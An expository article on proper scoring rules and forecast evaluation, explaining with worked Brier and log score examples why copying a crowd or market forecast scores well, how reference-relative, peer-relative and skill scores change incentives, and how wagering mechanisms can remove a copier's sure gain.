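# Scoring rules and the copying of reference forecasts

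## Proper scoring rules and why they permit copying

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the outcome and returns a number. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to check weather forecasts. Economists now use them to get people to state their beliefs, statisticians use them to fit models, and public forecasting sites use them to rank their members. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory common to all these uses.

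The best-known scoring rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best average score should report what she believes. A proper rule gives her no reason to adjust her forecast to suit the formula, but it doesn't stop her from taking the forecast from someone else. Questions of any public interest usually have a *reference forecast*, which is a forecast available to the forecaster or the scorer, such as the median of a crowd, a market price or a fixed baseline. *Copying* means reporting that forecast, or something close to it, without adding information of one's own. Copiers often score well because the reference is often good.

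### The Brier score and the log score

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a future event. If the event either happens or does not, the forecast can be a single number p, the stated probability that it happens. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. The commoner form today counts the event once and runs from 0 to 1. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. It never rises above zero,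 and higher is better. (Some authors put a minus sign in front and look for the lowest value, which changes nothing of substance.)

| Score for a forecast of 70% | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Log (higher is better) | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |

The last column is the average of the two scores, weighted by the chance of each outcome. For the Brier score, that is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

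The two scores differ most near certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a public forecasting site, compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast scores about 0.009 better if the event happens and 2.3 worse if it does not. Under the Brier score, it scores only about 0.018 worse if the event does not happen. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a log score of minus infinity.

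### What properness guarantees

Many sensible-looking formulas are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six, and everyone knows that the chance is about 17%. Honest forecasters average 0.72 under this formula. Forecasters who say 5% average 0.80, and they would do even better by saying 0%. Under the log score, honest forecasters do better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for those who say 5%.

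A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score, calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, than her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) cite in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, is proper but not strictly proper. It is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%, so she has no reason to misreport her belief but also none to report it exactly.

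That the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines to prove. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p her report. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not contain p, so her report does not affect it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so her expected score is smallest when she reports her own belief.

The term q(1 − q) is the expected penalty due to uncertainty about the outcome, which remains even when a forecaster states the exact chance. It is 0.21 at 70% and 0.0475 at 95%. The term (p − q)² is the added penalty for misreporting, which is small for small departures. Misreporting by ten percentage points adds 0.01.

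### Why an honest forecaster may copy

The proof holds wherever q came from. Suppose the crowd's median stands at 70% and the true chance is also 70%. One forecaster reads the median, thinks it is right and enters 70%. Another spends a week studying the documents and arrives at 70% without looking at the crowd's forecasts. Both report what they believe, and both expect a Brier score of 0.21. Any other strictly proper rule would also give them equal expected scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that the expected score depends only on the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, so a mimic with the same joint distribution as the original earns the same expected score.

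Brier saw a version of this and considered it an advantage of his score. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart did best by saying 30% every time, which scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale, or 0.21 on the modern one. Since nobody knows the frequency in advance, Brier advised such a forecaster to use the long-run climatological rate. He was comparing this with feigning certainty, and repeating the climatological rate is clearly better than that.

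How much a forecaster gains by copying a reference forecast depends on how much information it contains. A fixed baseline contains almost no information. For example, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A climatological forecast contains the historical record. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day, Gneiting and Raftery suggest a smoothed version of past readings for 4 July. An aggregate, which is one forecast computed from many (a mean, a median, a geometric mean), contains information from all its members. A market price also combines many people's information, if traders have put their knowledge into it. Metaculus reports that its own crowd median, like most aggregates, beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it, because it is less noisy, less biased and more often up to date. Copying such an aggregate will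 usually beat a forecast that one person has spent a week on. A scorer can subtract the reference's score from the forecaster's, so that an exact copy earns zero, but this also changes the forecaster's incentives in other ways.

Proper rules still reward information. Suppose the crowd forecasts 70% on a batch of questions because it cannot distinguish the half that have a 90% chance from the half that have a 50% chance. The copier still averages 0.21. A researcher who can distinguish them improves on this, averaging 0.17, the mean of 0.09 and 0.25. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that more information always improves the expected score of an ideal forecast, unless the forecast would have been the same without it. A copier who loses nothing by copying falls under this exception.

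The researcher therefore gains only 0.04 per question from her work, which may not be enough to justify the effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that all proper rules do equally well at getting an expert to report her final belief, but they differ in how much effort they lead her to put into gathering information first. In its example, an expert can flip a coin as many times as she likes before forecasting, and the number of flips she makes depends on which proper rule is used. A forecaster who already has a decent reference forecast available for free may well gather no information of her own.

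### Copying, herding, exaggeration and updating

People who complain about copying often mean several behaviours at once, only some of them dishonest. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 60% probability on her own and then sees that the crowd's forecast is 70%.

- She may reason that the others know things that she does not, settle on 66%, and report 66%. This is reasonable *updating*. A proper rule asks for the belief she holds after weighing everything, other people's views included.
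- She may remain convinced of 60% and report 66% anyway. This is *herding*, reporting a value closer to the consensus than one's own belief.
- She may believe 60% and report 50%. This is *exaggeration*, or anti-herding: a value further from the consensus than one's own belief.
- She may drop her own analysis, or never have made one, and enter 70%. This is copying. It is an honest report if she thinks the crowd is right.

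By her own estimate, the herding worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0036 and the exaggeration worsens it by 0.01. Updating and honest copying don't worsen it at all. A proper scoring rule therefore mildly discourages herding and exaggeration, but it doesn't discourage a forecaster from copying a source she trusts. Outside rewards can easily outweigh penalties this small. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) mentions experts who stay near the expected consensus to protect a reputation and others who overstate their differences to build one.

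It can also be hard to distinguish updating from copying. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives a standard example in which investors decide one after another whether to buy. Each has a private signal that is right with probability above one half, and each sees her predecessors' decisions but not their signals. The first follows her signal. If she buys, the second also buys if her own signal agrees, and flips a coin if it does not. If both have bought, the third does best to buy whatever her own signal was, and so does everyone after her. From the third investor on, nobody can infer an investor's signal from her decision, although everyone is reasoning correctly. If signals are right 55% of the time, the herd makes the wrong choice with probability 0.434, barely below the 0.45 for a lone investor following her own signal. This result depends on investors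 being able only to buy or decline. Someone who states a probability reveals more of what she knows, so a crowd of forecasters need not herd in this way.

It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which behaviour produced a forecast. A forecaster who reports 70% when the crowd is at 70% may have copied the crowd, done her own research without looking at it, or started at 60% and been persuaded by it. A formula that uses only the report and the outcome must give her the same score in all three cases. Looking at many forecasts is of limited help, because people who read the same news reach similar views without imitating anyone. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and think that distinguishing it from intentional herding may be impossible in practice.

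In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt got conflicting results from three tests on three decades of exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies. A test that related forecasters' revisions to their distance from the current consensus indicated herding in 86% of cases. When they used the previous consensus instead, only 44% of cases gave a significant result. A third test, based on forecast errors, found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and found exaggeration more often than herding in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt lean towards differences of opinion, noise and over-reaction as the explanation. Their results are a good reason to distrust any finding of herding that rests on a single test.

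### What the scorer wants

Whether copying is a problem depends on the purpose of the score. A scorer may want truthful reports, new information, or a fair ranking of forecasters, and a rule can serve one of these aims while failing another. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish using scores to elicit honest and careful forecasts from using them to rank competitors. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) designs a marketplace where a buyer pools several forecasts, and it requires a scoring rule that also rewards valuable predictive information and ranks forecasters by what they contribute.

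For truthful reports a strictly proper rule is enough, and a copier who believes the number meets the standard in full.

A forecast can be less accurate than the crowd's and still add new information. Suppose the true chance is 80%, the crowd says 70%, and an independent forecaster says 95%. Copying the crowd gives an expected Brier score of 0.17, which is better than the independent forecaster's 0.1825. But the average of 70% and 95% is 82.5%, with an expected score of about 0.161, better than either. The independent forecast improved the average because its error happened to lie on the other side of the truth from the crowd's. A copied forecast would have left the average at 70%. The Brier score of a single forecast does not measure this *incremental information*, which is how much a forecast improves prediction of the outcome once the reference forecast is already in use.

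Copying can even make an average somewhat worse, because it dilutes new information. If nine people forecast 70% and a tenth, who has news, forecasts 90%, the mean rises to 72%. If ninety copiers had already joined the nine, it would rise only to 70.2%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe crowd forecasts that become "sticky" for this reason, particularly when the copiers do not return to update. They are less concerned about newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly using their own judgement, since these adjustments may be enough to improve the crowd forecast.

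A fair ranking also needs more than properness. Raw averages are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions, because the unavoidable term q(1 − q) varies between questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.21 should skip every question whose chance lies between 30% and 70%, even if she knows that chance exactly, because answering would worsen her average. She would still be truthful whenever she answered, but she would skip questions where the crowd may most need help.

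Proper rules can rank forecasters differently even on identical questions. Suppose that each event in a long run has a 10% chance, and that one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 20%. Their Brier scores average 0.098 and 0.100, which puts the first ahead. Their log scores average −0.47 and −0.36, which puts the second well ahead. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however many outcomes come in. A scorer therefore has to decide beforehand how heavily to penalize a forecaster who gives a very low probability to an event that then happens.

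## Scores measured against a reference forecast or against other forecasters

A scorer can try to avoid rewarding copying by rewarding only improvement on what was already public. The scorer can subtract a reference forecast's score, subtract the other forecasters' average score, or divide by the reference's score. Subtracting the reference's score gives a copier of the reference a score of zero, but it doesn't change how forecasters rank. Subtracting the other forecasters' average can guarantee a copier a net gain. Dividing by the reference's score usually makes the rule improper.

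### Subtracting the reference's score

A *reference-relative score* is a forecaster's score minus the score of one reference forecast on the same question. Because a lower Brier score is better, it is easier to subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means that the forecaster beat the reference. If r is the reference forecast, p the report and y the outcome, the score is

(r − y)² − (p − y)².

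Suppose the crowd says 70% and a forecaster says 90%. She scores 0.09 − 0.01 = +0.08 if the event happens and 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32 if it does not. Anyone who repeats the crowd's 70% scores zero in both cases.

The score is still proper, because the forecaster cannot change the first term. If her belief is q, she expects

(r − q)² − (p − q)².

The unavoidable term q(1 − q) appears in both Brier scores and cancels. The forecaster's best report is p = q, for which she expects a score of (r − q)², the squared distance between her belief and the reference. The penalty for misreporting is (p − q)², the same as under the plain Brier score. A forecaster who believes 60% when the crowd says 70% therefore loses 0.01 in expectation by copying the crowd under either rule. Subtracting the reference lowers the copier's score to zero but doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to disagree with the crowd.

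Some forecasters have doubted that the subtraction is harmless. Colin, in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy*, considers rain forecasters at the US National Weather Service who compete on Brier score with automated guidance. If the guidance says 50%, a forecaster who says 0% gains 0.25 if it stays dry and loses 0.75 if it rains. Colin concludes that she would be foolish to say 0% even if she strongly felt it was right, and that forecasters will learn to report something between the guidance and their own beliefs. But a forecaster who is certain of a dry day expects to gain the full 0.25 by saying 0%. One who sees a 10% chance of rain expects to gain 0.16 by saying 10% and 0.15 by saying 0%, so the larger penalty only discourages her from overstating her confidence.

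Colin's remedy squares the distance between forecast and guidance, and counts it as a gain if the forecaster moved towards the outcome and as a loss if she moved away. This rule is improper. Suppose the guidance is 30% and she believes 40%. An honest report has an expected score of −0.002, while a report of 0% has an expected score of +0.018, so she does best by moving away from her belief.

The proof of properness requires that the forecaster cannot influence the reference. Suppose that a site uses the mean forecast of n people, including the forecaster herself, as the reference. If she moves her forecast towards the others', she expects the reference to score worse. Setting the derivative of her expected score to zero shows that she should move 1/(n + 1) of the way from her belief to the others' mean. For example, if there are ten forecasters, her belief is 60% and the other nine average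 70%, her best report is about 60.9%. This incentive to herd is small, and the scorer can remove it by leaving her forecast out of the reference.

A copier also gets zero only if she copies the forecast that the scorer subtracts. Metaculus's Baseline score compares forecasters with a fixed forecast of 50% on yes-or-no questions, rescaled so that a perfect forecast earns 100. Someone who repeats a crowd that correctly says 80% earns 28 points on average. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no formula fixes this, at least among scores that are averages over separate questions. No such score can be proper and also give every constant forecast the same expected value, and so treat all unskilled forecasters equally. Under a proper score, a forecaster who knows only the long-run frequency must do better by reporting it than by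 reporting some other constant.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that a reference-relative score often leaves a leaderboard exactly as it was. This is an unrefereed preprint from a developer of forecasting systems, but the proof is short enough to check. If everyone answers the same questions, then

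average reference-relative score = average Brier score of the reference − forecaster's average Brier score.

The first term on the right is the same for everyone, so ranking by the left-hand side gives the same order as ranking by Brier score. The same holds for any reference forecast and any scoring rule, as long as the scorer takes the difference between the two scores.

A copier who led the table before the subtraction therefore still leads it afterwards. Suppose a market's prices have an average Brier score of 0.15, a copier matches them, and two independent forecasters average 0.16 and 0.17. Their reference-relative scores are 0, −0.01 and −0.02. A score of zero means the copier added nothing to the market's forecasts, but she still ranks first. If a site published a column of "advantage over the market" beside its Brier column, both would rank the forecasters in the same order.

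The preprint checks this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a public benchmark that puts the same questions to many language models. The two rankings were identical in every round, and the term that should be constant varied between models by less than one part in a quadrillion, which is rounding error.

If forecasters answer different questions, the two rankings can differ. Suppose that Ann answers only hard questions, on which she averages 0.23 and the market 0.25, while Beth answers only easy ones, on which she averages 0.10 and the market 0.09. Beth has the better Brier score, but Ann has the better reference-relative score. To separate skill from the choice of questions, the preprint uses a standard statistical model in which each score d is a sum of effects:

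d = overall level + forecaster effect + question effect + noise.

The reference's score on a question is the same for every forecaster who answers it, so adding it to their scores changes only the question effect. The estimated forecaster effects are therefore the same whether d is the reference-relative score or the Brier score with its sign reversed. Once the scorer has adjusted for difficulty, the reference again does not affect the ranking.

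The preprint illustrates this with 23 superforecasters, people selected for their strong forecasting records, who had answered different subsets of 56 market questions. Their ranking by unadjusted advantage over the market had a correlation of only 0.358 with their Brier ranking. After the adjustment, the two methods gave the same forecaster effects to about fifteen decimal places.

Vaticinus Research attributes the unadjusted difference entirely to selection. That slightly understates what the subtraction does, since it removes the term q(1 − q), which makes raw Brier averages unfair to people who answer uncertain questions. The subtraction leaves in the reference's own error, which also varies between questions. The statistical model deals with both, but only if enough questions have answers from several forecasters. Ann and Beth have no question in common, so the model could compare them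 only if other forecasters' answers linked their two sets of questions.

### How averaging other people's forecasts yields a sure gain

A *peer-relative score*, such as Metaculus's Peer score, is a forecaster's score minus the average score of the other forecasters. Subtracting that average keeps a proper score proper, because the forecaster cannot change the others' scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) proves this for a mechanism that scores forecasters in random pairs by the difference between their quadratic scores. With the other forecast held fixed, the payment is a proper score minus a constant.

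A peer-relative score also ranks forecasters in the same order as the raw score if everyone answers the same questions. With n forecasters, a forecaster's lead over the average of the others is n/(n − 1) times her lead over the average of the whole group. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed scoring against the whole-group average in 2004, and Chun and Shachter use this method as their main example of a "competitive" scoring rule in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012).

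What separates the peer-relative score from the reference-relative one is that it pays a copier more than zero. Let m be the mean of the other forecasts, p₁ to pₙ. Each of their errors splits into two parts, pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y). Squaring and averaging gives

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (pᵢ − m)².

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, so

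average Brier score − Brier score of the mean = variance of the forecasts.

The right side does not contain the outcome y, so a forecaster who reports the mean of the others' forecasts always beats their average score by the variance of those forecasts.

Three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. If it does not, the same scores occur in reverse order, so the average is again 0.31. A newcomer who knows nothing about the subject can report 0.5, score 0.25 either way, and beat the average by 0.06. This is *arbitrage*, a profit made whatever the outcome, here by reporting a value between other people's forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, note that a single forecaster can do this in betting schemes built on relative scores.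 They and others have designed payment rules to prevent similar gains by groups.

The sure gain is compatible with properness. A newcomer with belief q who reports p expects

variance + (m − q)² − (p − q)².

If she believes 60%, copying the mean gives her a certain score of 0.06. An honest report scores 0.15 if the event happens and −0.05 if it does not, so she expects an average of 0.07. Honesty is still better on average, but she could get most of that expected score by copying the mean without any thought, and a cautious forecaster may prefer the certain 0.06.

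Peer-relative scores sum to zero across forecasters, so the copier's gain comes from the others. If the event happens, their peer-relative Brier scores are as follows:

| Forecast | Score before the copier joins | Score after the copier joins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.495 | −0.46 |
| 50% | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| 80% | +0.405 | +0.34 |
| 50% (the copier) | | +0.06 |

The most accurate forecaster loses the most, and the least accurate one has her loss reduced. More copiers would compete for the same gain. With k copiers at 50%, each earns 0.18/(k + 2), so ten of them would earn 0.015 each. If everybody copied, the variance and the gain would both be zero.

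The gain grows with the square of the disagreement. Chun and Shachter compare two forecasters at 20% and 80% with two at 40% and 60%. The first pair disagree three times as much, so the gain from reporting 50% is nine times as large. Chun and Shachter are concerned with groups of forecasters who each receive an ordinary Brier score. The members can agree to report their mean and then share a larger total, whatever the outcome. An intermediary, such as a website that collects forecasts and passes on a single one, could keep the gain without the forecasters knowing. Under a peer-relative score, one person can make the same gain alone.

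### The sure gain in Metaculus Peer points

The Peer score uses the log score and multiplies the result by 100. Since an average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, it can be written as

Peer score = 100 × (ln of her probability for the outcome − ln of the others' geometric mean for that outcome).

For forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.431. The probabilities against the event are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which have the same geometric mean. A newcomer who reports 0.5 therefore gains ln(0.5/0.431) = 0.149, or 14.9 Peer points, whether or not the event happens.

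For an arbitrary set of forecasts, let a be the geometric mean of the probabilities for the event and b the geometric mean of the probabilities against it. A geometric mean is always below the arithmetic mean unless all the numbers are equal, and the two arithmetic means add up to 1. So a + b is less than 1 whenever the forecasters disagree. If the newcomer reports a/(a + b), the probability she gives to the event is a/(a + b) and the probability against it is b/(a + b). Her advantage is then the same in both cases:

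ln(a/(a + b)) − ln(a) = ln(b/(a + b)) − ln(b) = −ln(a + b).

This is positive because a + b is less than 1. In the example, a + b is about 0.862, which again gives 0.149.

The report that guarantees the newcomer the largest gain depends on the scoring rule. If the others say 40%, 50% and 90%, the best report under the Brier score is their mean, 60%, which guarantees a gain of 0.047. Neyman and Roughgarden, who use these forecasts as an example of collusion, calculate that any report from 54.6% to 63.7% would also beat the others' average score whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, the best report is 64.5%, which earns 13.3 Peer points either way. Reporting 60% would also guarantee a gain, of about 6 points if the event happens and 25 if it does not.

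The median is riskier to copy. In this example it is 50%, and copying it loses 12 Peer points if the event happens and gains 48 if it does not. Copying it therefore gains points on average unless the true chance is above about 80%. On a site that shows only the median, a forecaster would have to estimate the spread of individual forecasts to find a sure gain. She can still expect to do well by copying the median, because it has a positive Peer score on most questions, according to Metaculus.

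Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that these are two cases of a general result. For a yes-or-no question and any strictly proper rule where higher scores are better, let D(p) be the score for a forecast p if the event happens minus its score if the event does not. D(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) for the log score and 2p − 1 for the Brier score with its sign reversed. The report whose D equals the average D of the other forecasts beats their average score by the same amount under both outcomes.

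This amount is positive because the rule is proper. A forecaster who believed that report would expect it to score better than any different forecast, and so better than the average of the others. Her advantage is the same whatever happens, so she gets exactly the advantage she would expect. Every strictly proper rule therefore allows this sure gain if the scorer subtracts the others' average score. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no other report guarantees as large a gain.

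### Dividing by the reference's score

Meteorologists often express improvement as a ratio. The Brier *skill score* is

1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score).

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a copy of the reference and negative for anything worse than the reference. If the denominator is a fixed number, the skill score is a rescaling of the difference. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the example of a long-run climatological rate calculated from separate data, for which the skill score is proper. But if the scorer divides by the score that the reference actually received, the denominator depends on the outcome.

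Suppose that a scorer calculates the ratio for each question separately and then averages. With belief q, reference r and report p, the forecaster expects

1 − [q(1 − p)²/(1 − r)² + (1 − q)p²/r²].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

q(1 − p)/(1 − r)² = (1 − q)p/r²,

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [r/(1 − r)]².

The odds of her best report equal the odds of her belief times the square of the reference's odds. If belief and reference are both 80%, the odds are 4 × 4² = 64, so her best report is 64/65, or about 98.5%. An honest report scores zero. The exaggerated one scores 0.994 if the event happens and −0.515 if it does not, which averages 0.69 by her own belief.

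The exaggeration improves the forecaster's expected score because the scorer divides her squared error by 0.04 if the event happens and by 0.64 if it does not. A given squared error therefore counts sixteen times as much when the reference was nearly right, so she should try harder to reduce her error in that case.

| Belief | Reference | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 94.1% |
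| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |

In the third row, a forecaster who thinks the event has a 20% chance does best by copying a reference forecast that gives it a high probability. Her honest forecast would have an expected score of −2.25, while the copy would score zero. A score intended to measure improvement on the reference therefore gives her an incentive to hide her strong disagreement with it. In the last row, honest forecasting is the best strategy only because a reference forecast of 50% has the same Brier score whether or not the event happens.

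The meteorologist Allan Murphy identified the problem in 1973, in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*. By hedging he meant reporting anything other than one's belief. He showed that two skill scores, one defined for individual forecasts and the other for a whole collection, are improper. The individual score could encourage considerable hedging. The collective score generally encouraged only modest hedging, which shrank as the collection grew, and it was approximately strictly proper for 100 forecasts or more.

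The 80% example follows the same pattern. Suppose the questions are independent, the forecaster's belief and the reference forecast are both 80% on every question, and the scorer divides the forecaster's total Brier score by the reference's total. The best report is 98.5% with one question, 96.9% with two, 87.2% with ten and 80.6% with a hundred. With many questions, the reference's total is nearly predictable, so dividing by it is nearly the same as dividing by a constant.

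Mason claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score was proper. Gneiting and Raftery reply that his argument rests on unjustified approximations, and Jolliffe and Stephenson also reject it. Wheatcroft adds in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that the ratio forms of the Brier and log scores are statistically biased. A weather service can still publish a skill score for a season's forecasts, but the score is a poor basis for rewarding forecasters on a few questions. Murphy identified standardized versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper.

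### What a reference does change

Subtracting the reference forecast's score affects whether people answer, which questions they choose and how much the scorer pays for information, but it doesn't change a forecaster's best report or the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions.

Under the plain log score, a forecaster who could skip a question and receive zero would always skip it, since zero is the score of a perfect forecast. Under a reference-relative score, copying the reference scores zero, so a forecaster gains nothing by copying instead of skipping. If she disagrees with the reference at all, she expects a positive score from answering. Metaculus's Baseline and Peer scores both give zero for any time before a forecaster's first prediction. Under the Baseline score, skipping is therefore equivalent to forecasting 50%. Under the Peer score, skipping is worse than submitting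 the average of the others' forecasts, which would have earned 14.9 points in the example above, so the score in effect rewards people for joining a question just to copy.

A forecaster who can choose her questions will look for those where the reference is most likely to be wrong, because her expected score is the squared difference between the reference and her own belief. Colin gives an example with two forecasters on dry days. One says 10% when the guidance says 30%, and gains 0.08. The other says 40% when the guidance says 50%, and gains 0.09 despite a much worse forecast, because the guidance was also worse. Directing effort to weak references is useful if the scorer wants to correct a crowd's mistakes, but it distorts a ranking that is meant to be fair.

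The questions a forecaster should answer also depend on whether the site adds up her scores or averages them. If it ranks by total, she should answer every question on which she expects a gain. If it ranks by average, she still has a reason, as with raw Brier scores, to skip questions that would lower her average, even if she could improve on the crowd.

Paying for reference-relative scores can save a lot of money. In the earlier example, the researcher averaged a Brier score of 0.17 and the copier averaged 0.21. If a scorer pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), the researcher earns $83 per question and the copier $79, so nearly all the money pays for information that was already public. Paying $2,000 times the reference-relative score would give the researcher $80 and the copier nothing. The reward for doing the research would rise from $4 to $80 per question, at about the same cost per researcher.

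However, the researcher must now accept losses. If she says 90%, the crowd says 70% and the event does not happen, she owes $640. If the scorer waives all losses, the rule becomes improper: on a question where she believes the probability is 50% and the reference also says 50%, she could report 100% and expect to collect $250. A flat fee large enough to cover the losses would keep the rule proper, but the copier would collect the fee too. Peer-relative payments sum to zero, so they cost the scorer nothing, but the forecasters as a group earn nothing for their information.

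## Payment rules under which copying earns nothing

Peer-relative payments cost the organizer nothing, but a copier can make a sure gain from them at the other forecasters' expense. Some payment rules remove this gain by comparing each forecaster with a single forecast computed from everyone else's, so that anyone who reports that forecast earns zero. Groups that coordinate their reports can still profit, and the known rule that stops them from making a sure gain needs much larger payments. Removing the copier's gain doesn't increase the reward for research, which depends on the shape of the scoring rule.

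### Weighted-score wagering

A *wagering mechanism* collects a forecast and a stake from each participant, and divides the pooled stakes among them after the outcome. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, propose a version in which a participant's net payment is

stake × (her score − average score of all participants).

The average weights each participant's score by her stake. Any strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1 can be used, such as 1 − (p − y)². The log score cannot, because it has no lower limit. The payments always add up to zero, so the organizer needs no money of her own. Nobody can lose more than her stake, because two scores cannot differ by more than 1.

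Suppose three forecasters have staked $10 each on 20%, 50% and 80%. A newcomer who can see these forecasts stakes $10 and reports their mean, 50%. Whether or not the event happens, her Brier score is 0.25 and theirs average 0.31. The average over all four is 0.295, so she is certain to collect $10 × (0.295 − 0.25) = $0.45.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) rewrites the formula as a set of bets between pairs of participants, which makes her profit easier to understand. In each pair, the participant with the worse score pays the other. If the event happens, the newcomer receives $0.975 from the forecaster who said 20% and pays $0.525 to the one who said 80%. If it does not happen, the two forecasters swap roles. Because the squared error grows faster than the error itself, she always wins more from the forecaster who was badly wrong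 than she loses to the one who was nearly right.

She can report a forecast near the mean, rather than the mean itself, and still be sure of not losing money. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) derives the full range of such reports, which in this example runs from 44.3% to 55.7%. Her profit grows with her stake, but with diminishing returns. A $30 stake earns $0.90, and no stake can earn more than $1.80, which is the others' combined stakes times the variance of their forecasts.

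The stakes do prevent people from profiting by opening extra accounts, which they can do under simpler peer-relative scores. In this example, one copier earns 0.06 under the unstaked Brier version, while a person with ten copying accounts would earn 0.15 in total. Under the weighted-score mechanism, splitting a stake among several accounts with the same forecast does not change their combined payment, a property designers call *sybilproofness*.

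Lambert and colleagues prove that their mechanism and close variants of it are the only ones with five properties:

- The payments add up to zero.
- Payments do not depend on who the participants are.
- Honest reporting is best.
- The mechanism is sybilproof.
- The mechanism is *normal*, meaning roughly that a participant does not benefit when a rival's forecast improves.

An organizer who insists on all five must therefore accept the copier's sure gain.

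The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that participants do not change their beliefs when they see what others report or stake. If they do learn from each other, they have a slight incentive to misreport, according to the 2014 paper, because the total amount staked may be correlated with the outcome. This incentive shrinks towards zero as each person's stake becomes a smaller share of the total.

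The copier also needs to know the other forecasts. Chen and colleagues note that participants in a one-shot mechanism with sealed reports cannot calculate the report that guarantees a profit. Participants may be able to estimate that report closely on a site that displays its crowd forecast.

### Scoring against the others' aggregate

The no-arbitrage mechanism of Chen, Devanur, Pennock and Vaughan changes one term in the formula. Instead of subtracting the average of the others' scores, it subtracts the score of an aggregate of their forecasts. A participant's net payment is

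stake × (others' share of all stakes) × (her score − score of the others' aggregate).

With the Brier score, the aggregate can be the mean of the other forecasts, weighted by stake. The newcomer who reports 50% is then scored against an aggregate of 50%, so her payment is zero. The table shows all the payments if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the forecasters at 20% and 80% swap payments.

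| Participant | Weighted-score mechanism | No-arbitrage mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$3.45 | −$3.60 |
| 50% | +$0.45 | $0 |
| 80% | +$2.55 | +$2.40 |
| 50% (the newcomer) | +$0.45 | $0 |
| Organizer | $0 | +$1.20 |

The new rule deducts from each participant's payment the sure gain that a copier could have made in her place. The deduction is the whole $0.45 for the newcomer and $0.15 for the forecaster at 80%. Since a participant cannot affect her own deduction, reporting honestly is still her best strategy. The organizer keeps the deductions, which add up to $1.20 here.

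Chen and colleagues prove that, under the mechanism, honest reporting is strictly best, an honest participant never expects to lose money given her own beliefs, and no individual is sure to gain. With a suitable aggregate, the organizer also never loses money and the mechanism is sybilproof. They also prove that any payment rule that changes smoothly with the forecasts and has the first three properties must pay a positive multiple of the difference between the participant's score and the score of some reference forecast she cannot influence.

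The mechanism gives up exact budget balance and normality. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three people with equal stakes forecast 10%, 40% and 70%. The second person earns nothing because the other two forecasts average 40%, the same as hers. If the first person moves from 10% to 40%, that average rises to 55%. The second person, who still believes 40% is correct, now expects to gain $0.15 if each stake is $10, even though a rival has just adopted her forecast.

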